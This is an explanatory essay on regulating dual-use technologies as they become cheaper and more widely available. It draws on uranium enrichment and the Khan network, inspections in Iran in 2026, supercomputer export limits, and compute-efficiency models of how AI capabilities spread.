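# Regulating powerful technologies as they become cheap and widely available

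## What wider access does to oversight

A technology is democratised when more people become able to use it because it is cheaper, requires less skill or is easier to obtain. Most technologies that spread this way give governments little cause for concern. Dual-use technologies, which have both ordinary and seriously harmful uses, are the exception, because wider access also lets in people who intend harm. Governments have responded in quite different ways to this problem with uranium enrichment, high-performance computers, encryption, the ingredients of drugs and explosives, synthetic DNA, drones, colour copiers, 3D-printed guns and AI.

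In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) caution against hearing the word "democratisation" as praise. They found AI companies using it for four things: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits and a wider say in governance. These can conflict, since a public with a say may choose to restrict use. People can also benefit from a tool without using it themselves. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers have much use for drug-discovery software, which can also find toxins, but the medicines it yields can reach anyone.

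Definitions of dual use differ on whether they include accidents. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* gives two definitions, one limited to deliberate misuse and a broader one that includes unintended harm. The choice matters in practice because checking a buyer's intentions doesn't stop a careless buyer from causing harm. In some cases the harmless and harmful versions of a technology barely differ. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous drone that delivers packages and one that delivers explosives.

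Oversight is the ability of a public authority or supplier to see who uses a technology and for what, and to stop some uses. The definition includes suppliers because they often know more than the state does. For example, a bank sees a customer's cash deposits long before any investigator asks about them.

### Price, skill and supply

Expensive equipment is easier to oversee because only organisations with premises, staff and accounts can afford it, and because such large purchases attract notice. Once the same equipment costs as much as a phone, the buyer could be anyone with a bank card.

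Skill is a separate barrier. People usually acquire it over years in universities and workplaces where their identities are known, but simpler interfaces let users skip that stage. Skill requirements can still fall more slowly than prices. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Emerging Technology Intersections and Partnerships for Counterproliferation* (2020), a participant asked whether online videos could supply the tacit knowledge (know-how gained through practice) behind complex technologies. Margaret Kosal, who works on technology and security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, pointed to research showing that complex science remains difficult even with such help. Counting cheap machines therefore overstates how many people can do something dangerous with them.

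More suppliers weaken oversight even if price and required skill stay the same. A single seller can stop a sale by refusing a suspicious customer, but if there are fifty sellers, the customer may buy from another. Switching to another supplier, ingredient, method or country after one source comes under control is called displacement. New suppliers can also appear when someone copies a technology. Seger and colleagues report that Google researchers, citing possible misuse, withheld the code for a technique that imitates artistic styles, but one person reproduced it within 11 days and published the result.

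*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as costs fall, a rule that applies to a fixed level of capability will cover smaller and smaller parties, perhaps one day individual citizens. The paper describes oversight on that scale as both impractical and undesirable.

### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Falling costs do not simply let small players catch up with large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to explain why. The model concerns AI, but much of the reasoning applies to other technologies in which more money buys more performance.

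A developer spends an amount of money *i* on compute, the computing power that goes into training an AI model. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, *f_h(i)*. The efficiency of the algorithms then determines the performance *p* that those operations yield:

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Both functions improve over time, as chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. For example, training one standard image classifier cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. This improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that an actor with a fixed budget reaches a higher level than before. As a result, the leaders move ahead while others reach the leaders' earlier level.

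Pilz and colleagues describe how three kinds of developer reach an unnamed "Capability X": a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small group. Their example has no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the timing. Suppose that X costs $1 billion at first, that its cost falls tenfold every two years, and that the three developers have budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 respectively.

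- After two years X costs $100 million, and the large investor gets it.
- After six years X costs $1 million, and the company gets it. The large investor's budget now buys what would have cost $100 billion at the start.
- After ten years X costs $10,000 and is within reach of the individual. The large investor still has 10,000 times as much to spend, and has long since moved on to other capabilities.

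Eight years pass between the first developer and the last. In this simplified version the length of the wait depends only on the ratio between the budgets and the speed at which costs fall:

*wait = log(largest budget ÷ smallest budget) ÷ log(yearly factor by which cost falls)*

If costs fell tenfold every year, the wait would shrink to four years. The wait does not depend on how hard X was to reach in the first place.

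Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defences can be prepared. Pilz and colleagues call it the "critical period". Governments can use this time to repair vulnerable systems, stockpile protective equipment or tighten control of other items an attacker would need. Toner writes that delaying wide release or forecasting the capability sooner could lengthen the buffer. Forecasting matters because nobody can use the buffer to prepare until somebody recognises the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a developer may learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

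The biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first, but the model behind this prediction makes simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them can change the result. It holds budgets constant, gives every developer the same efficiency gains, and lets each use only the AI models it has trained. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and kept some improvements secret, which lengthens their lead. Smaller actors can get a capability immediately if a finished model is published or stolen. They may also catch up if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which extra money adds little. And some dangerous capabilities may never have been expensive. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* mentions specialised models that predict how viruses interact with their hosts, which may need so little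 compute that a regulator who watches only the biggest spenders would miss them.

Evidence from outside AI is less formal but supports the same conclusion. Kosal told the National Academies workshop that the state developing a technology has an initial advantage, and that non-state groups learn over time to adapt it to their own purposes.

How wider access affects oversight depends largely on whether a rule covers the most advanced systems or any system with a fixed capability. The most advanced systems may stay in few hands for a long time, but a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, becomes available to more people each year. In Toner's thought experiment, a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

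### The arithmetic of monitoring

Suppose an authority or supplier checks every user of a technology and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. Suppose also that ten users mean harm and, optimistically, that the check catches them all.

| Users | Innocent users flagged | Harmful users flagged | Chance that a flagged user means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 | 10 | about 91% |
| 100,000 | about 100 | 10 | about 9% |
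| 10 million | about 10,000 | 10 | about 0.1% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. With 1,000 users, nearly every alarm is worth investigating. With 10 million, investigators who spend one working day on each alarm need about 45 years of staff time to find ten people. Reducing the false alarms to one again would require a false alarm rate 10,000 times lower.

If the number of harmful users grows in proportion to the total number of users, the ratio of true to false alarms stays the same, but the number of alarms still grows. A larger staff can review them all, but the cost rises at the same rate as the number of users.

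Lie detectors raised this difficulty in practice. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002) presented a US scientific committee's findings with the example of an agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies also fails about 1,600 innocent people. If the agency adjusts the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches only two spies. The committee found neither result acceptable.

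The full study, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), measures the trade-off by the number of false alarms for each correct one. That number depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold for calling a result suspicious, and the base rate (the share of guilty people among those tested). The base rate matters by far the most. A test that would be hopeless for finding spies works well on a group of 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, because between 83% and 98% of those who fail it are guilty. An overseer can therefore gain more by narrowing the group tested than by buying a better test.

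Mass screening can also be worthwhile when false alarms do little harm. Schneier (2005), in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, notes that a card company can resolve a mistaken fraud alert with a phone call. A mistaken terrorism inquiry is a far greater burden on both the investigators and the person under suspicion.

American rules on cash show what reporting by sellers looks like at full scale. Banks and other financial institutions must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million reports in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Police and other agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the main government portal. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation, so it came to cover ordinary transactions. Adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880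 by 2023 and eliminated at least 90% of the reports.

The archive of reports is still useful. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that collects the data, counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity. Of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% involved a main subject with at least one filing on record, but only 11.7% began with a filing. So investigators mostly search the reports after they have a suspect, when the base rate of crime is high. The 88.6% figure may overstate the archive's usefulness, because anyone who handles a lot of cash will have filings, whether or not those filings helped solve the case.

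### More users, more misuse, more defenders

The expected number of misuses is the number of users multiplied by the share who try to do harm, so the total can rise while the share falls. If 10,000 specialists use a technology and one in 10,000 misuses it in a given year, the expected number of cases is one. If 10 million members of the public then start using it, and they are a hundred times less likely to misuse it, at one in a million, the expected number rises to about eleven. If a single case could be catastrophic, the more relevant figure is the chance of at least one, which rises from about 63% to near certainty.

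Brundage and colleagues describe two further changes when automation reduces the work an attack takes. Those who could already carry out the attack can do so more often, and targets once too minor to justify the effort become worth attacking. The paper gives the example of a fraudulent email tailored to one victim, which used to take hours of skilled research.

The multiplication can mislead if "user" means only someone who owns the equipment. Causing harm usually also requires other materials, some skill and a motive, and people with a motive may prefer simpler means. Kosal reminded the workshop that the attackers of 11 September 2001 carried box cutters and mace spray.

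Wide access also helps defenders. Software that searches programs for vulnerabilities can be used by engineers to fix them as well as by intruders to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers' more advanced models could find weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. How much defenders benefit depends on the field. In biotechnology, they suggest, even a very capable system may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker system designed.

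Restricting a technology also takes it away from defenders and ordinary users. Bombers in Mosul added chlorine to vehicle bombs in late 2006 and 2007, although shrapnel caused most of the casualties. The Iraqi government then restricted chlorine, which was mainly used to make water safe to drink. According to Kosal, many people died in the cholera outbreaks that followed.

### Chokepoints and the tools of control

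If watching every user would take too many resources, an overseer can look for a chokepoint, a stage in the supply chain that all users depend on and that is run by few enough parties to supervise. Enriched uranium is the standard example. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says nuclear control has required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, but judges it at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on that physical bottleneck.

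A chokepoint can also be a profession or a type of business. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might be able to stop, even if they don't commit it or mainly profit from it. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. The approach only works if clients have few alternatives, since a client turned away by one accountant can look for a less careful one.

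Controls can act on materials, makers, sellers, buyers, devices, uses or published knowledge. The main tools are these:

| Tool | Where it mainly acts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Materials, makers, sellers | Makes an activity unlawful without an authority's permission |
| Export control | Makers, sellers, knowledge | Requires government permission to send goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people |
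| Performance threshold | Makers, sellers, devices | Sets a measured level of power above which a licence, report or check applies |
| Customer screening | Sellers, buyers | Checks a buyer's identity and purpose before a sale or before granting access |
| Registration | Buyers, devices | Puts owners or their devices on a list that an authority can search |
| Tracing | Materials, devices | Connects a recovered item to its source or buyer, for instance by serial number |
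| Built-in control | Devices | Places a limit in the product itself, as in a copier that refuses to copy banknotes |
| Liability | Makers, sellers, uses | Makes a party answer for harm that it caused or could have prevented |

Controls on materials or manufacturers may involve only a handful of companies, but they burden harmless customers as well as dangerous ones. Penalties for harmful use spare harmless users but, except as a deterrent, take effect only after the damage is done. Bernardi and colleagues consider measures that make an attack less likely to succeed or reduce the loss when it does. These can work even after everyone has the technology, though people disagree about whether they should replace restrictions or only supplement them.

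Published knowledge is the hardest to control, because an authority can delay publication but is unlikely to be able to recall what people have already copied. It may still be able to control the physical things needed to use that knowledge. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders if instructions for making a pathogen are easy to find.

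## Uranium enrichment: a technology whose spread was slowed

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* explains that uranium-235, the useful form of uranium, makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. Enrichment raises that share to 3% to 5% for a power reactor and about 90% for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a separate plant has to extract it from the used fuel.

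Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing the material for a nuclear weapon the most difficult step in building one, which makes it the natural step to control. A country that does not buy or steal enriched uranium has to build and run a plant to make it. Enriched uranium is also a physical material, so inspectors can weigh it, seal it and check it against records.

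Toner's thought experiment imagined a bomb that needs less and less uranium. In practice it was the enrichment plant that shrank.

### What inspectors count

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed states will eventually disarm. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Its inspectors check a government's accounts of its nuclear material against what they find on site.

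According to Wood and colleagues, safeguards are meant to deter governments from making a bomb by enabling inspectors to notice a diversion early enough for other governments to intervene. Safeguards do not physically stop a government from making one.

To plan inspections around that aim, the agency needed numerical goals. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group proposed figures for four of them in 1977. The first was the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The others were how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that amount, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The agency accepted the figures as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements.

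The false alarm goal involves the same trade-off as the polygraph. No plant measures its material perfectly, so an agency that treated every small discrepancy as a diversion would keep accusing innocent governments. The IAEA at least has fewer than 200 governments to watch, but it will have more inspections to do if more countries build nuclear plants. In *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a volume of essays on nuclear power and weapons, Sokolski reports contributor Patrick Roberts of Virginia Tech's concern that these inspections will produce more false alarms and that the agency may respond by filtering out more of them.

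### Smaller plants that are harder to find

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous plants. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage in which R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares the wartime plant at Oak Ridge with later technology. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant with gas centrifuges, machines that separate the two kinds of uranium by spinning. Such a plant could make enough material for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp put the price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

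This is an extreme case of the access effect, because a small engineering firm could now do work that had once required a great power at war.

The smaller plants were also harder to find. Reactors give off heat that satellites can detect, and diffusion plants used huge amounts of power. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant draws roughly as much power per square metre as a catering business, about one-sixtieth as much as a diffusion plant, and can look like any other industrial building.

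A centrifuge plant poses a risk even if inspectors visit it regularly. According to Wood and colleagues, a government could switch it from making reactor fuel to making weapons material within days, possibly before other governments could agree on a response. A plant just large enough to supply one commercial reactor could produce material for dozens of weapons a year. Because these plants have a lawful use, owning one does not show whether a government intends to build weapons.

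Earlier controls on plutonium had encouraged this shift by pushing demand towards enriched uranium. In a chapter for Sokolski's volume, Kemp explains that governments worried about plutonium promoted reactors that were poor at making it for weapons. Those reactors needed enriched uranium, which in the 1950s and 1960s came mainly from the United States and the Soviet Union. Their customers wanted to be independent, and the centrifuge gave them a way to enrich their own uranium. When the United States briefly stopped taking new orders in 1973, self-sufficiency looked even more important.

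American officials saw the danger early. Two declassified studies by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated how long different kinds of country would need to produce weapons material with centrifuges (National Security Archive, 2012).

| Kind of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
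| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years, with some imports | 7 years, with some imports |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The 1964 estimates were that secrecy would delay an industrial or intermediate country by two or three years, and that a non-industrial country could not succeed without help. These estimates should be treated with some caution because they were forecasts, and the later figures are longer than the earlier ones.

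Secrecy was already failing. In 1960 the United States began to classify centrifuge research and persuaded its allies to do the same, but by then it had published reports by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war. In his chapter, Kemp counts nine countries that had successful centrifuge programmes within a decade.

### The Khan network

When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan was working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He copied centrifuge blueprints, collected information about suppliers and returned to Pakistan, where he built the plant that produced material for the country's first bomb.

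Khan had blueprints, but Pakistan also had to buy equipment abroad, and European companies were willing to sell it. According to Bunn's *Countering Nuclear Black Markets by Strengthening Nonproliferation Culture*, many countries had yet to join the treaty, export laws were rudimentary or missing, and governments were often keener to promote nuclear exports than to restrict them. Some of those involved persuaded themselves that more nuclear-armed states would mean fewer wars. Others reasoned that if they refused, a competitor would make the sale. The National Security Archive describes the American effort to slow Pakistan's programme as half-hearted because Cold War priorities took precedence.

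Khan later began selling enrichment technology himself. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987, and Libya and North Korea also bought from him. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting.

Some suppliers did not know they were part of the network. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge components believing they were for the oil industry. Bunn lists the methods buyers used to mislead sellers, including front companies, false certificates about the final user and shipment through third countries. These methods hid who would end up with the goods, which export controls depend on knowing.

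Bunn estimates that thousands of companies handle something useful to a weapons programme, but that only a handmade few make certain key items, so a change of attitude at one of those few can matter a great deal. Leybold, a maker of vacuum equipment, supplied both Iraq's programme and Khan's network. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found its products in Iraq, and the company faced an American criminal investigation and possible loss of business. Its board brought in new managers, who overhauled its approach to sensitive exports. Bunn presents this as a success, but it took a threat to the company's future to bring it about. A small firm that depends on one large contract would find it harder to refuse a suspicious order.

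### Two repairs

Iraq had exposed a weakness in inspections as well as in export controls. Inspectors concentrated on the material that governments declared, and nobody outside Iraq knew about its centrifuge programme until after the war. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had a protocol in force that year. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. In 61 others, it could conclude this only for the material those states had declared. Iran signed a protocol after its hidden plants were exposed in 2002 and followed it for a time, but did not ratify it.

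The second fix came in 2004, when the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to adopt export controls and to make private trafficking in enrichment technology a crime. The resolution addressed the uneven national laws that had let Khan's suppliers operate, but Wood and colleagues point out that poor countries have trouble putting it into practice. Enforcing export controls requires customs officers who can recognise sensitive equipment.

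### Kemp's argument: motive over means

Both repairs would work best if countries needed foreign help to build centrifuges. But Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods.

Kemp's main evidence is the history of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. In his chapter for Sokolski's volume, he finds that 14 of them reached a level suitable for making weapons without foreign help. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the number at 13. Small teams typically took about two years to get a basic machine ready for production, mostly with the tools of the 1960s and 1970s. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the technical barrier had gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing moved beyond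 what centrifuges required.

Kemp gives Khan less importance than most accounts do. The design Khan stole was advanced, hard to build and incomplete, and Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have progressed faster by developing a simpler machine on its own. Iran and Libya had started programmes before they dealt with him. Kemp identifies only two countries, South Africa and Iraq, where foreign help clearly brought a useful capability closer, and in both cases the help came from experienced German engineers.

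Many countries could have made weapons material but few built weapons, so something other than technical ability must explain the difference. Sweden and Italy, for example, developed centrifuges but did not build weapons. Kemp told MIT News that most capable countries seem satisfied with having the option to build them. They value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than an arsenal, and many regard giving up nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible state.

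Kemp distinguishes the means to build a bomb from the motive. Export controls make a bomb harder to build, while alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and international norms make a government less likely to want one. Either could explain why few states have nuclear weapons, so the small number alone is not proof that export controls worked.

The diplomatic record partly supports Kemp. Political pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on outside protection, but failed on Pakistan and Iran. Libya gave up its programme in return for sanctions relief and better relations. North Korea responded to offers of aid in 1994, but it still had its reasons for wanting a weapon and later resumed the programme.

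### What the controls bought

Kemp does not propose abolishing export controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he accepts that they restrict the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. They can also make the work harder for a government that is bad at running research, as Libya's was. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says Kemp also recognises that controls create extra work for a state that has to develop everything itself. The disagreement is mostly about how valuable such delays are.

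Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2018) argue in *Preventing Black-Market Trade in Nuclear Technology* that export controls are valuable. Blocked purchases have sometimes slowed weapons programmes and raised their costs. On this view, export controls complement diplomacy because the delay gives negotiators more time to change a government's mind.

Controls have also helped to expose programmes, and Kemp's own chapter contains some of the best evidence for this. The Soviet Union's first large centrifuge plant stayed secret for 34 years, and American intelligence remained unsure about China's for almost two decades. Neither country had needed a black market, but Libya did. Its programme escaped notice for about 16 years, yet much of what American intelligence eventually learned about it concerned its purchases. Khan's customers became easier to find because intelligence agencies were watching him.

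Kemp raises the possibility that if governments shut down the black market completely, a determined state might develop centrifuges alone and be much harder to detect. A supplier already under surveillance may be more useful to investigators, for a while, than one they have shut down, but waiting also lets the customer receive the goods.

Kemp's sample includes only countries that succeeded, so it cannot show how often others would fail. Many of the countries that developed centrifuges independently were rich and industrial, including Sweden, Japan and Australia. Kemp believes that programmes such as Pakistan's and Iran's would almost certainly have succeeded without help, but nobody can check this. An earlier study, Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, found that few states seeking nuclear weapons had succeeded without help. The two findings conflict less than they seem to,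 because Albright counted states pursuing weapons, while Kemp counted states that built centrifuges for any purpose.

Gheorghe (2019) makes a stronger case for the importance of supply in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*. Fewer countries can obtain what a weapons programme needs when suppliers form a cartel than when suppliers compete and buyers can play them off against one another. Rivalry between great powers makes a cartel harder to maintain, so nuclear weapons could spread faster in a world with several competing powers. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, counts more than thirty states that have sought the bomb. Motive alone does not easily explain why far fewer got one, although some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to supply.

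Early forecasts are often used to show how well nonproliferation has worked, but they differed widely. Knox and Squassoni (2021) recall that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that up to 25 more states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine countries have them today. A US Defense Department memo from the same year predicted eight new nuclear states, for a total of twelve, only three more than there are now. The memo listed cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions and moral pressure as reasons other countries would hold back, and most of these concern motive.

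Export controls on nuclear technology can hardly explain why Kennedy's warning did not come true, because they were still weak or missing in many countries when his decade ended in 1973. They more plausibly explain some of the restraint since then. The evidence suggests that controls delayed several programmes and helped to reveal others, while alliances, treaties and national interests did more to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low.

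### Inspection in Iran in late 2026

Military attack can also remove the means of making nuclear weapons, but its results have depended on whether the target could rebuild. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Kemp argues that the attack strengthened Iraq's nuclear ambitions and drove it to develop centrifuges in secret. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria, which had relied on North Korean help, did not replace it.

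In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan whose condition is unclear. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities. More nuclear facilities were attacked in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged plant.

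At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran says monitoring cannot go ahead under military threat. Its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

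Safeguards depend heavily on access, as the Isfahan plant shows. Iran declared the plant to the agency on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters, the agency reported in November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

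## High-performance computers: an export limit that kept rising

High-performance computers forecast the weather and help engineers design cars and aircraft. They can also simulate nuclear explosions, which lets a government with past test data improve its weapons with fewer tests. For this reason, the United States requires exporters to get a licence to sell computers above a set speed to certain countries. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised the limit seven times between 1993 and 2002.

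The early controls worked fairly well. In *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, Johnston (1998) explains that the first supercomputers were large, few in number and needed long-term help from their makers, so a foreign laboratory could hardly acquire and run one in secret. The main makers were in the United States and Japan, whose governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. By the late 1980s, buyers had other ways to get the same speed.

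### Measuring speed and sorting countries

The rule measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, sets out the calculation. An exporter works out how fast each processor performs arithmetic, adjusts this for the size of the numbers the processor handles, and combines the scores of all the processors.

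GAO reviewed the computer rules several times. Its *Export Controls* (1999) includes manufacturers' performance estimates for computers built with one model of Intel processor. A computer with a single processor was estimated at 1,283 MTOPS, and one with eight at 8,983, or seven times as much. These are theoretical maximums, and a computer's speed on a real program could be quite different.

From January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes.

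| Tier | Countries | Speed above which a sale needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe | No limit |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and much of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost all sales prohibited |

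In tier 3, a university could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for a weapons laboratory was 2,000 MTOPS. The exporter had to work out which kind of customer it had.

### Seven increases

The limit a president announced did not always take effect immediately or at the level announced. A separate notification level also applied from February 1998, after Congress required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling computers above a certain speed to tier 3 countries. If a reviewing department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

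The table shows the limits, in MTOPS, for countries such as Russia and China, and the dates they took effect. It draws on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, and on GAO's reports and the published rules. Before 1996, the limit was the speed at which a computer counted as a "supercomputer" and faced the strictest rules, but slower machines also needed a licence for some destinations, including China.

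| Announced | Licensing limit, civilian buyers | Licensing limit, military buyers | Notification level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | None |
| September 1993 | 2,000 announced, 1,500 from February 1994 | Same as civilian | None |
| October 1995 | 7,000 from January 1996 | 2,000 from January 1996 | 2,000 from February 1998, under the new law |
| July 1999 | 12,300 at once | 6,500 from January 2000 | 6,500 from January 2000 |
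| February 2000 | 20,000 at once | 12,500 from August 2000 | 12,500 from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 at once | 28,000 at once | 28,000 from February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 from early 2001 | Same as civilian | 85,000 from March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 from March 2002 | Same as civilian | 190,000 from March 2002 |

Accounts differ on why the limit that took effect was lower than the one announced in 1993. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Japan objected to 2,000, while Johnston credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The text of the 1994 rule fits the first explanation better, since the two countries had agreed on 1,500 and the United States was still seeking 2,000.

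Between the announcements of September 1993 and January 2002, the limit rose from 2,000 to 190,000, which is 95-fold in 100 months:

*doubling time = 100 months ÷ log₂(95) ≈ 15 months*

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives a "nearly thousandfold" increase because it starts from 195. The limit rose unevenly. For civilian buyers in tier 3, it stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and rose 27-fold in the next two and a half.

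Ordinary computers were improving at a similar rate. According to GAO, a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored about 408 MTOPS in 1998, twice the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. These figures imply that desktops doubled in speed every 15 to 19 months.

How long a fixed limit lasts depends on that rate. Suppose the limit is *R* times the speed of an ordinary machine, and ordinary machines double in speed every *d* months. They then reach the limit after this many months:

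*time until an ordinary machine reaches the limit = d × log₂(R)*

The civilian limit of 7,000 was about 17 times the speed of the 1998 computer, so it would have lasted roughly five or six years. Doubling the limit would have added less than 20 months. A regulator therefore has to keep raising the limit or eventually require licences for office computers. Rules for AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute face a related difficulty.

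Raising the limit kept the government's attention on the fastest machines but ended its control of those below the new level. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, gives the example of the Joint Strike Fighter, an advanced American warplane designed on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. By the time of the hearing, military buyers in Russia and China could buy computers that fast without a licence.

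### The argument that control had become impossible

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart made the main case for higher limits in *Building on the Basics* (1995). The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned the study, and the administration relied on it heavily for the 1996 rules. They argued that whether a computer could be controlled depended on how hard it was to track and how much government and industry were willing to spend on tracking it. Small, cheap machines sold in large numbers through resellers were the hardest to track, especially if owners could upgrade them.

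They argued that a computer model could no longer be controlled about two years after it went on open sale, because its first owners were by then replacing it and the maker might not know where the old machines went. On this reasoning, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995, and those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

Buyers could also add speed after the sale. Owners of some computers could install more processors without the maker's help or knowledge, so a machine sold below the limit could later exceed it. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into a cluster, in which each machine works on part of a problem. If linking caused no loss of speed, about 17 of the 1998 personal computers would have reached the 7,000 limit.

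In 1998, government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers. Clusters were much better documented. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the licensing limit was 28,000. One Indian facility on the Commerce Department's list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programmes advertised its own cluster design.

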